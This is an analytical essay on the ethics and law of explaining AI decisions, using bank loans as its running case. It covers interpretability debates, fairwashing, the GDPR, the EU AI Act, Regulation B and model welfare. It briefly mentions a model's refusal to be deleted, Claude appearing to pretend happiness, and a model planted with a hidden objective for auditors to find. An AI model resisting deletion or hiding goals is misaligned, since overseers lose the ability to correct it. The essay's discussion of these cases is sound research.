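Brand and Nannini argue that a model cannot trade places with a loan applicant, so it cannot owe her anything, but the loan officer who uses the model can. If he approves a recommendation he does not understand, his only reason is that the AI said so, and he is acting as the model's instrument. An explanation gives him reasons he can examine and adopt or reject. For Brand and Nannini, its moral value is that it keeps a person involved who can answer for the decision.

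This works only if the explanation is true, as they acknowledge. Suppose the officer reads that the applicant's income was too low, when the model actually relied on her sex. He will adopt a reason that had nothing to do with the recommendation and defend the decision more confidently than if he had been given no explanation. This danger is realistic, since in many experiments explanations made people agree with an AI whether or not it was right. The argument is also more about what the officer needs than what the applicant is owed. If the bank fully automates the decision, there is no officer, and the duty has to fall on whoever chose to use the model.

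### Justification in place of explanation

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that people affected by a decision are owed a justification, not an explanation. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, a man donates blood because he wants the free test for a disease he fears he has. His motive explains the donation but does not justify it, because he could have gone to his doctor for a test without putting patients at risk. Babic and colleagues argue that LIME and SHAP are presented as giving the model's motivating reasons but provide only an approximation built afterwards. They would abandon the claim to provide those reasons and have people defend the decision itself.

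Suppose an algorithm ranks 100 patients who need a kidney, and Tom comes 57th. To justify his place, the hospital would have to appeal to considerations such as medical need, how likely a transplant is to succeed and a commitment to ignore race. Now suppose the first 50 places went to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the last 50 to Black patients in their twenties who are in good health. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify Tom's place, however well the hospital explained the calculation.

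They also deny that trust requires understanding. Nobody fully understands how paracetamol relieves pain, but people trust it because of clinical experience and the institutions that test and regulate drugs. Understanding can also reduce trust. If a simple, transparent and otherwise fair algorithm for allocating organs lowered a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car, anyone who understood it would trust it less.

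The sports car example is also a problem for Babic and colleagues' position, because patients could object to the rule only after finding out about it. Until then, the hospital could have sincerely justified its decisions by medical need without anyone knowing that the justification was incomplete. Their main analogy, a court of appeal that reviews a judge's stated reasons and not her private motives, has the same problem. They concede in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would be relevant. A loan model with a hidden bias against women is more like the bribed judge than an honest judge whose psychology is obscure.

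A justification therefore needs evidence that the stated grounds are the real ones. This evidence can come from outside the model. For example, the bank could switch only the applicant's sex on thousands of past applications and count how many decisions change, though this would miss the effect of indirect signs of sex, such as a career break.

### Whether explaining an opaque model helps

Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, argues that explanations produced afterwards for an opaque model have no ethical value. If a classifier calls a mole cancerous, a biopsy can show whether it is right, and a list of influential features gives the doctor no further control. No similar test can show whether a candidate was the best person for a job or an applicant deserved a loan. In those cases people need to judge the reasons for the decision, so an explanation would be valuable if they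 could rely on it.

Robbins thinks they cannot, because a model may use combinations of features that stand in for race without anyone recognising them. He compares the explanation to a second hiring committee that guesses why the first one chose someone, without speaking to its members. He argues that people cannot check the guess, just as they cannot check a translation from a language they do not know.

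The biopsy argument covers only mistakes in which the classifier calls a harmless mole cancerous. If it calls a cancerous mole harmless, the doctor may not order a biopsy, and the error can go unnoticed. Similarly, a bank learns which approved applicants fail to repay but never learns whether the rejected ones would have repaid.

The comparison with translation is also too pessimistic. People can test a translator on sentences whose meaning they already know, and Anthropic did something similar when it planted a hidden objective in a model and asked auditors to find it.

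The argument about stand-ins for race is stronger, but it supports a narrower conclusion. A model may have used sex even if the explanation does not mention it, but if the explanation does mention sex, and changing only that detail reverses the decision, the applicant has good grounds for complaint. Robbins accepts that explanations can suggest hypotheses to scientists, for example about an unknown sign of skin cancer. Someone can test the hypothesis of discrimination in the same way.

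### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Robbins recommends avoiding opaque models wherever interpretability is required. The best-known argument for this comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018). *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* points out that if an explanation matched a model perfectly, it could replace the model. Any other explanation is sometimes wrong. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the reader does not know when.

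An explanation can also match a model's predictions but give the wrong reasons for them. Courts in the United States use a commercial score called COMPAS to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin objects that age and criminal record are correlated with race, so a model that used only those two could produce similar predictions. ProPublica's model might have matched many of the COMPAS scores without using the same factors.

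COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information. If staff enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error, because 1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person

- is male and aged 18 to 20,
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, or
- has more than three prior offences.

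A defendant could check this rule by hand, see that it counts being male against him, and object. A readable rule can still be unfair, but the unfairness is much easier to find.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use an opaque model when an interpretable one performs equally well. Her weaker proposal is that organisations using opaque models should have to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. This would at least show how much accuracy, if any, the opaque models add.

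Her evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as age or income. When she helped predict failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the researchers gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data. She wrote that she had never met a high-stakes application that needed a fully opaque model, but that was before banks or hospitals could use large language models.

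### Whether an interpretable language model exists

The most ambitious attempt so far is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe building a library of over 33,000 named concepts, labelling more than a trillion tokens of training text with them, and inserting a layer of concepts just before the model's output. The score of each possible next token is an exact sum of contributions from these concepts and a remainder. In a loan decision, a reader could see how much a concept such as unpaid debt added to the score for "rejected", and an engineer could remove that contribution.

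The design also gives integrated gradients a better neutral baseline. Steerling-8B was trained to fill in hidden words, so it has a symbol for "no information here" that appeared throughout its training.

However, the concept layer makes only the last step readable. The layers below it, which determine which concepts become active, form an ordinary transformer. The instruction-trained version also uses the top 32 named concepts and the top 128 unnamed ones. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, notes that strict concept layers often lose accuracy because the chosen concepts leave out information the task needs. Unnamed concepts can hold that information, but people then have to work out what they mean, as with an SAE.

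The instruction-trained version averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.4% for Meta's Llama 3 8B and 27.9% for the older Llama 2 7B. The gap to Llama 3 does not fairly measure how much interpretability reduces performance, because Madsen and colleagues used much less computation for training. In more controlled experiments over a thousandfold range of computation, they found that the concept layer reduced performance slightly and that the reduction did not grow with scale. This is encouraging, but Kimi K2 has about 125 times as many parameters as Steerling-8B, and nobody has shown that the pattern holds at that size. *Concept Layers* (2025) describes a method that needs less computation, which adds a readable layer to an existing language model.

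Rudin's stricter rule would therefore still allow some uses of large language models, since no interpretable model matches the best of them. But it would probably stop a bank from using a language model to decide on a loan from a 20-field form. If applicants also send letters and payslips, the bank could use a language model to extract the facts and a published points system to make the decision. The extraction would remain opaque, but an officer could check each fact against the documents.

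### Stating uncertainty and limits

Some organisations will use opaque models anyway. The arguments above suggest that, for their explanations to be honest, these organisations should state how often the method is wrong and what it leaves out, because readers cannot work this out from the explanation itself. Rudin suggests calling an approximation of a model a "summary of predictions" instead of an explanation.

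A company could test its method on models with known faults and publish the results. It could then ask readers what they would conclude from an explanation that does not mention sex. If most conclude that sex played no part, the warning has failed.

The main objection is that warnings, like the permanent disclaimer in the experiments on reliance, may make people more cautious without improving their judgement. A specific warning may do better than "explanations may contain errors", which gives an applicant nothing to act on. If she reads that "this method missed the use of sex in 3 of 10 test models", she has a reason to ask for another check.

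### Choosing among conflicting explanations

Fairwashing, or making an unfair model look fair, can deprive people of the chance to contest an unfair decision, as Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues point out in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*. It is also hard to detect because a misleading explanation can agree closely with the model's decisions, so an auditor cannot treat a high fidelity score as proof that an explanation is honest.

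A company can mislead people even if every explanation it gives is technically correct. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) took one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset and used ten algorithms to find what would have to change for approval. One algorithm found no answer. Of the nine answers from the others, one changed only the applicant's other investments, another changed only the bank account, and a third changed all 14 features, including the applicant's sex. The bank could send any of the nine, and the applicant would not know that the others existed.

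Whether this freedom is harmful depends on whose interests are at stake. Goethals and colleagues use Bordt and colleagues' (2022) distinction between cooperative and adversarial situations. Engineers debugging their own company's model want the most useful explanation and benefit from having several, whereas a bank facing a possible discrimination complaint has a reason to prefer the least damaging one. Goethals and colleagues also cite Barocas and colleagues (2020), who observed that the power to choose gives companies considerable room to promote their own welfare. Besides avoiding liability, a company might use this power to increase its profits or promote its own beliefs.

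A bank that sends a customer the least damaging of several reasonable explanations, because it is the least damaging, does wrong in the same way as an expert witness who runs five tests and reports only the one that favours her client. To prevent this, the bank could fix its method and settings before it sees a case, and keep a record of them. An auditor could then generate several reasonable explanations for each decision and check which one the bank sent. With five explanations per decision, a choice unrelated to the bank's interests would produce the least damaging one in about 20 of 100 letters. If the auditor found it in 60, the bank would have to give a good reason for its method other than its own interests.

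Applicants who want to reapply and those who suspect discrimination need different explanations, so a fixed method may serve some of them badly. One answer is to send both kinds. Goethals and colleagues cite research suggesting that applicants can benefit from more than one explanation, but a long letter may make the relevant part harder to find.

### Equal quality for different groups

An explanation method can be accurate on average but inaccurate for a minority. Suppose it matches the model for 97% of 900 applicants in one group and 70% of 100 applicants in another. The overall figure is 94.3%, but people in the smaller group are ten times as likely to receive a wrong explanation. If they challenge a decision, they will more often argue against reasons the model never used. Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) raise this issue in *The Road to Explainability Is Paved with Bias*.

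The obvious test is to report faithfulness and stability separately for each group. Comprehension is also worth testing, since in John-Mathews's experiment the explanations helped people with higher education notice discrimination more than they helped others.

Small groups make such comparisons uncertain. With 50 people and a measured accuracy of 70%, the true figure could plausibly be up to 13 points higher or lower. The bank would also need to know each person's group, which some applicants will not want to reveal. And it could achieve equality by making explanations worse for the majority. A minimum standard for every group guards against this better than a rule that only limits the gap.

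### A real chance to object

Contestability is the ability to challenge a decision effectively. It differs from recourse. Recourse advice such as "borrow less next time" may be good, but it does not help someone whose payslip the bank misread.

Babic and colleagues give three reasons for requiring a justification, which also apply to contestability. Justifying a decision exposes the decision-maker to scrutiny, makes people think about their criteria, and shows respect for the person who loses out. They would not require a justification everywhere, because justifying every trade made by a financial algorithm would be pointless. Decisions about scarce medical care, however, seem to demand one. For cases in between, they suggest giving a justification on request, much as a court hears an appeal only when someone brings it.

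A bank could test whether people can object to its decisions by putting a known mistake, such as an income with a missing digit, into some trial applications. It would then count how many volunteers find the mistake from the letter explaining the decision, how many get someone to review it, and how many receive a corrected decision. Even a clear letter could fail to get a decision corrected if nobody at the bank has the authority to change it.

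Companies often object that people will game a system they understand. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should reward real improvement, so that someone who raises her credit score becomes more creditworthy. This reply is only partly convincing, because models also use features that only correlate with creditworthiness, and people can change those without becoming more likely to repay. A bank could still show an applicant the facts it used about her, and let her correct them, without publishing every threshold. People with time and confidence will make the most use of review on request, so reviewing a random sample of rejections as well would catch some errors that nobody reports.

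### Protecting people whom an explanation exposes

NLAs can reveal a user's gender or occupation even if she never states it, and the inference may be wrong. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, guessed without good evidence that a user was a native speaker of Russian. An explanation that recorded this guess could attribute a false nationality to her, which a reader might mistake for fact.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied NLAs to randomly chosen conversations whose users had allowed Anthropic to train on them, and to others flagged for harmful content or attempts to bypass safeguards. Someone who agrees to training may not expect researchers to read a model's guesses about her. Brain recordings raise the same problem. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* reports that laws in Chile and four US states protect direct recordings of nerve activity, but that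 two ethicists consider these laws insufficient because companies can still sell what they infer by combining the recordings with other data.

A developer can measure the risk by writing conversations that imply known traits and counting how often those traits appear in the explanations when the task does not require them. Removing every such mention would hinder an auditor looking for sex discrimination, who needs to know whether the model inferred the applicant's sex. Limiting who can read the explanation is better than deleting the evidence. The auditor might see the inferred trait in a few hundred sampled cases, while the officer handling the application would not see it.

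Other people may also need protection. If a bank explains a decision by showing the most influential training examples, it may reveal the finances of former customers.

### Independent checks and misuse

Rudin observes that companies can profit from opaque models without being responsible for the quality of individual predictions. She compares these companies to the credit rating agencies that misjudged mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. A company that assesses its own explanations has the same conflict of interest.

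Outsiders are independent in a useful sense if they can choose which cases to examine, rerun the analysis, publish unwelcome results without permission, and receive the same pay whatever they find. Each condition is easy to check in a contract. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report would not have met the publication condition, because Anthropic could veto publication, though it did not.

Companies can reasonably reply that model weights are valuable and that activations may contain users' data. Auditors could work on a company's own computers, under confidentiality rules that protect the weights and data but allow criticism of the company. The auditors would still depend on the company for access, and might soften their criticism to keep it. A regulator or court that could require access would remove much of that pressure.

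Publishing a method also helps people who want to misuse it. An NLA that helps an auditor find out what a model has inferred about a user could help someone else profile users. Before publishing a method, a developer should ask what it would newly allow a malicious reader to do, and whether outside testers can use the method to cause harm. If they can, the developer could publish the findings and share the most dangerous details only with auditors.

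Secrecy can also do harm, since nobody can check a method that remains private, and a company can cite the risk of misuse to withhold work that would embarrass it. The decision about whether to publish should therefore involve someone who does not benefit from withholding the work. Research on deception can be worth publishing. Aïvodji and colleagues, for example, also proposed a way to measure the risk of fairwashing.

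### Whether reading or altering a model could wrong it

These standards all protect people, but a few researchers ask whether interpretability research could also wrong the model by inspecting or changing its internal states. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that earlier work on AI welfare lists surveillance and modification among the things that would be harms unless something outweighed them, although both are standard AI safety tools. *AI Welfare Risks* argues that near-future systems may have welfare and that reinforcement learning could harm them.

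The Jacobian lens provides some support for taking the question seriously. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compare the concepts it reveals with the human "global workspace", a brain system that in their theory makes selected information available for speech and reasoning. When Anthropic's researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in this part of Claude's activations, the model said a Spanish passage was in French but could still continue it in Spanish. The change affected what Claude could report but not its routine word prediction, which resembles the division between conscious and automatic processing in people.

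Dehaene and Naccache also list important differences: Claude has no body that could produce signals of pleasure or pain, no lasting memory of its conversations, and little activity of its own when nobody is using it. Critics object that none of this research shows that being Claude feels like anything. Dehaene and Naccache expect that objection to fade as scientists explain more of the mechanism. Even if they are right, a system that can report and reason about information does not necessarily suffer, and whether an experiment harms it depends more on whether it can suffer.

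People have duties to babies and animals, even though babies and animals cannot take part in reciprocal duties. Brand and Nannini's view that AI cannot take part in them either therefore does not settle whether people have duties to AI. Brand and Nannini set such cases aside because AI takes over the role of a rational adult, such as a bank employee. That role is relevant to whether a model can be responsible for a decision, but not to whether someone could harm it.

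Reading activations is the harder of the two practices to condemn. It leaves the computation unchanged, so it could wrong a model only if the model had an interest in keeping its states private. It might even benefit a model that had interests, because models' self-reports are unreliable. In an interview with Rodriguez, Robert Long, who studies AI welfare, describes Claude reporting loneliness between conversations and wonders whether it really feels any. The interview's introduction mentions that Claude activated neurons associated with pretending to be happy when asked what it is like to be itself. The forum post *You can't tell a conscience from a leash by watching* argues that reading a model's internal representations is ethically preferable to creating conditions meant to break a possible mind.

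Altering activations is more worrying than observing them, since it could in principle cause a bad state. But leaving a dangerous model unexamined could harm many people, whose capacity to suffer is not in doubt. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) argues that moral consideration is compatible with oversight and correction, and that a model's refusal to be deleted does not prove that it has welfare. It recommends making edits reversible and recording what happens to each altered version. Steering is usually reversible already, because researchers add a vector during one run and leave the stored weights unchanged. These precautions take so little effort that they are reasonable even for someone who thinks it very unlikely that a model can suffer.

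## What laws, standards and grading schemes require

Several laws already cover the bank's loan decisions. They require true reasons in plain language, but none specifies how closely an explanation must match the model or how stable it must be.

### The GDPR's right to an explanation

The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The leading interpretation of this phrase is the EU Court of Justice's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. The agency told her only that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

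The Court ruled that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used, and a company must explain its system even when the system is complex.

The words "actually applied" in effect require an explanation to be faithful, but the Court of Justice gave no test for faithfulness. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the agency to disclose its formula, CK's value for each factor, and a year of scores calculated by the same rule, so she could check the explanation. The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the protected information to a regulator or court, which then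 decides how much the person may see.

The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result. In John-Mathews's experiment, this kind of counterfactual explanation hid the influence of the applicant's sex. A bank whose model used sex would probably breach the ruling if it sent only such a counterfactual, because the applicant could not tell that sex was a factor.

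The right covers decisions that a company bases solely on automated processing and that seriously affect someone. According to Mondaq, the Court held in an earlier case that a credit score counts as such a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. A bank that buys scores from an agency therefore cannot avoid the rule just by having an officer sign each refusal. It is less clear whether the rule applies if the bank runs its own model and the officer actually weighs the recommendation.

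### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. *How should an explanation be?* (Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, 2025) describes the Act's Article 13, which requires the supplier of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for its users to interpret the output. The user here is the bank, not the applicant. The supplier's instructions must cover the system's accuracy and robustness, but the article doesn't require them to cover the accuracy and robustness of explanations.

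Article 86 gives the applicant the right to ask the bank for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right also covers decisions that an officer makes based on the system's output. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 13 from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and other systems on the same list. It did not postpone Article 86, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, so on paper Article 86 already applies.

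In practice, Article 86 may help few applicants before December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that define "high-risk" have been postponed until then. The Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use before that date, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that introduced its loan model in 2026 could argue that Article 86 does not bind it.

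Developers of general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT have separate duties under Articles 53 and 55. According to Reed Smith, regulators have been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Developers must document their models and help other companies understand what the models can and cannot do. For the most capable models, they must also evaluate and reduce systemic risks. Neither article mentions interpretability, so a developer can comply without using methods such as sparse autoencoders or circuit analysis.

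Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues nevertheless interpret the Act as imposing an almost general obligation to make AI interpretable. They rely partly on Article 4, which required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. That argument is weaker now, because the 2026 amendments only require companies to support staff in developing this knowledge.

The amendments also gave the Commission's AI Office the power to order companies to explain the AI systems it supervises directly, including those built into very large online platforms. The Office can fine companies for incorrect or misleading answers, so a company that gave an unfaithful explanation would risk a fine.

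### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, requires American lenders to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. But the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. According to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, lenders can use a sample form that lists common reasons, but they may not tick the closest one if the real reason is missing.

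The commentary lets lenders choose how to select the reasons, and describes two methods for scoring systems. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and the other uses the average among all applicants. Suppose an applicant has 20 points for income and 10 for employment. People who only just passed average 30 and 22, while all applicants average 38 and 24. Her biggest shortfall is in employment when she is compared with people who only just passed (12 points, against 10 for income), but in income when she is compared with all applicants (18 points, against 14 for employment). The lender could put either reason first and comply with the rule.

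Both methods are simple cases of Shapley values. When a score is a sum of points, the Shapley value of a factor is the applicant's points for that factor minus the comparison group's average. The rule therefore already allows a form of attribution. But a language model does not assign points to each factor, so it is hard to tell whether another method gives the "substantially similar" results that the commentary requires.

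In a 2022 circular on complex models, the CFPB warned that explanations produced after the fact only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate them. Another circular (CFPB, 2024) dealt with lenders that use AI and rely on the sample form even when its reasons are inaccurate. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal removed the explicit warning about approximations, but lenders with opaque models must still give accurate reasons.

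A true explanation may also be less useful to an applicant than it used to be. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the regulation has not included the "effects test" since 21 July 2026. Under that test, a neutral-looking practice could count as discrimination if it harmed one group more than another. If the bank's letter shows that a career break counted against the applicant, she can no longer use the test to argue that penalizing career breaks disadvantages women. She can still object if the model used her sex directly.

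### Voluntary standards

The US standards agency, NIST, published four principles for explainable AI in 2021, in a report numbered NIST IR 8312:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand them.
- **Explanation accuracy:** they correctly reflect how the system produced the output.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output.

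Explanation accuracy is another name for faithfulness. NIST sets no minimum score for it, and stability is not among the principles.

ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international technical specification from 2025, describes methods of explanation and helps organisations choose among them for different audiences and stages of a system's life, but it sets no pass mark. British guidance is broader, and its six kinds of explanation, listed in Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, include who is responsible for a system and what its developers did to make it fair. A bank could provide all six and still be wrong about why its model rejected someone.

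### The TRUST scheme

*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) proposes TRUST, a five-tier scheme that comes closer to testing the methods themselves. Its later tiers require stronger independent evidence.

| Tier | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|
| 1. Task-aligned foundations | The model is accurate, including for important subgroups, and the explanation is faithful and useful to its audience |
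| 2. Rigorous grounding | Independent experts can check the explanations efficiently |
| 3. Unifying understanding | The explanations are stable and mean the same thing to everyone involved |
| 4. Scope transferability | The method works on dozens of varied tasks, including some with known answers |
| 5. Targeted validation | The explanations lead to new predictions or actions that succeed in the real world |

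Expert time becomes a factor at the second tier because models produce outputs much faster than people can review them. Suppose the bank explains 10,000 refusals a month and an expert needs six minutes to check each explanation. Checking them all would take 1,000 hours, while checking a random sample of 200 would take 20. The sample will almost certainly include some wrong explanations if 3% of the total are wrong, but there is an 82% chance that it will include none if only one in 1,000 is wrong.

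Sanchez and Yu therefore recommend that experts concentrate on cases close to the decision threshold and on high-risk groups, and review explanations with the same logic together. Specialised AI systems could do part of the review once tested. The review should be blinded and include deliberately uninformative explanations, so that experts are less likely to accept an explanation just because it sounds plausible.

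At the third tier, similar inputs to the same model must produce similar explanations, because otherwise different people will draw conflicting conclusions. The explanations must also use words with shared meanings. For example, "bias" means a systematic error to a statistician but may mean discrimination to a regulator. Sanchez and Yu do not choose a stability measure or set a threshold, although different measures can give opposite results for the same pair of explanations. They also make no exception for unstable models, whose faithful explanations may differ between similar inputs.

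They graded four methods:

| Tier | iRF | CD-T | SPEX | GCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundations | Strong | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| 2. Grounding | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| 3. Understanding | Strong | Partly met | Not addressed | Partly met |
| 4. Transferability | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| 5. Validation | Strong | Not addressed | Not addressed | Strong |

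Iterative random forests (iRF) find combinations of factors, such as genes, that recur across many decision trees. The other three methods involve language models, and their main weakness is the mismatch between their output and what an expert needs to know.

Researchers applied CD-T to a BERT model that grades prostate cancer from pathology reports. CD-T finds a circuit of attention heads and then highlights the words those heads attend to most. Urologists found the highlighted words relevant to the diagnosis. But attention heads show how information moves through the model, not clinical reasons, and Sanchez and Yu see no clear evidence that doctors can reliably translate one into the other.

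SPEX hides parts of a prompt to find words that affect the answer in combination. Its developers compared the results with passages that people had marked as relevant, but the markings covered single words, not combinations. GCT uses a language model to describe what kind of text activates a brain region, then tests the description by having people in a scanner listen to a new story. This is why GCT did well at the fifth tier, but it lost marks at the first because the language model may oversimplify or invent part of the description.

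The grades are less independent than the scheme requires other people's evaluations to be. Yu helped develop all four methods, and work on iRF inspired the scheme, so it is unsurprising that iRF did best. Part of iRF's success at the fifth tier came from experiments already in the literature. In the study that ran new laboratory experiments, 4 of 5 predictions were correct, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 28% to 99%. Because iRF explains decision trees, its grades are not evidence that anyone can explain the bank's language model equally well.

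### The refused applicant's attribution

Suppose the bank refuses an applicant and sends her the Shapley values from the earlier example, 0.45 for her low income and 0.25 for her short employment. The rules would treat this attribution as follows:

| Text | What it requires | If the attribution is unfaithful | If it is unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | An intelligible account of how the bank actually used her data | Breach | No breach in itself |
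| AI Act, Article 13 | Information for the bank, from December 2027 | No duty to the applicant | No duty to the applicant |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The main elements of the decision, where no other EU law gives this right | Probably a breach | No breach in itself |
| Regulation B | The accurate principal reasons | Breach if a principal reason is wrong or missing | No breach in itself |
| NIST principles | An accurate explanation that she can understand | Fails, without legal consequences | Not covered |
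| TRUST | Evidence about the method | Fails tier 1 | Fails tier 3 |

The two numbers alone would probably not satisfy the GDPR, because few applicants would know what 0.45 means. Under Regulation B, the bank could leave out the numbers and write "income" and "length of employment". It would comply even if the true values were 0.35 and 0.35, as long as income and length of employment were the principal reasons. The bank must therefore name the right factors under the American rule, but it doesn't have to measure their size accurately.

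Instability matters legally when it makes a stated reason false or leaves one out. If two runs of SHAP on the same application put different factors first, a bank's letter that names both is still accurate, but one that names only the top factor may omit a principal reason, and the random seed determines which. The bank can reduce this risk by averaging many runs, which takes little computation.

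If the model itself is unstable, two nearly identical applicants may receive different letters that are both true, and the fault is in the model. The AI Act's robustness requirement for high-risk systems would cover this fault, but that requirement has also been postponed to December 2027.

It would be hard for the applicant to prove a breach, since she sees only the letter. CK was helped by the fact that the agency's information contradicted the refusal. Even so, the ruling from Luxembourg came more than five years after an Austrian court had decided in her favour. But courts do not always need proof that a particular explanation is false. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues describe a 2020 case in which a court in The Hague found a Dutch government fraud-detection system unlawful because the state had not provided enough information for people to understand its decisions or be confident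 they were lawful. That case concerned a public authority, and a private bank might not face the same standard.

None of these laws explicitly requires a scalable method, but lenders must be able to explain large numbers of decisions. An American lender that refuses an application has 30 days from receiving the complete application to notify the applicant, and must either give its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. A method that takes an expert several hours per decision is too slow for a bank with thousands of refusals a month. Under the GDPR, a model's complexity doesn't excuse a bank from explaining its decisions, so a bank that cannot accurately explain its language model's decisions would be safer using a points system to make them. Every factor would then have points, so the bank could use either of the CFPB's two methods directly.
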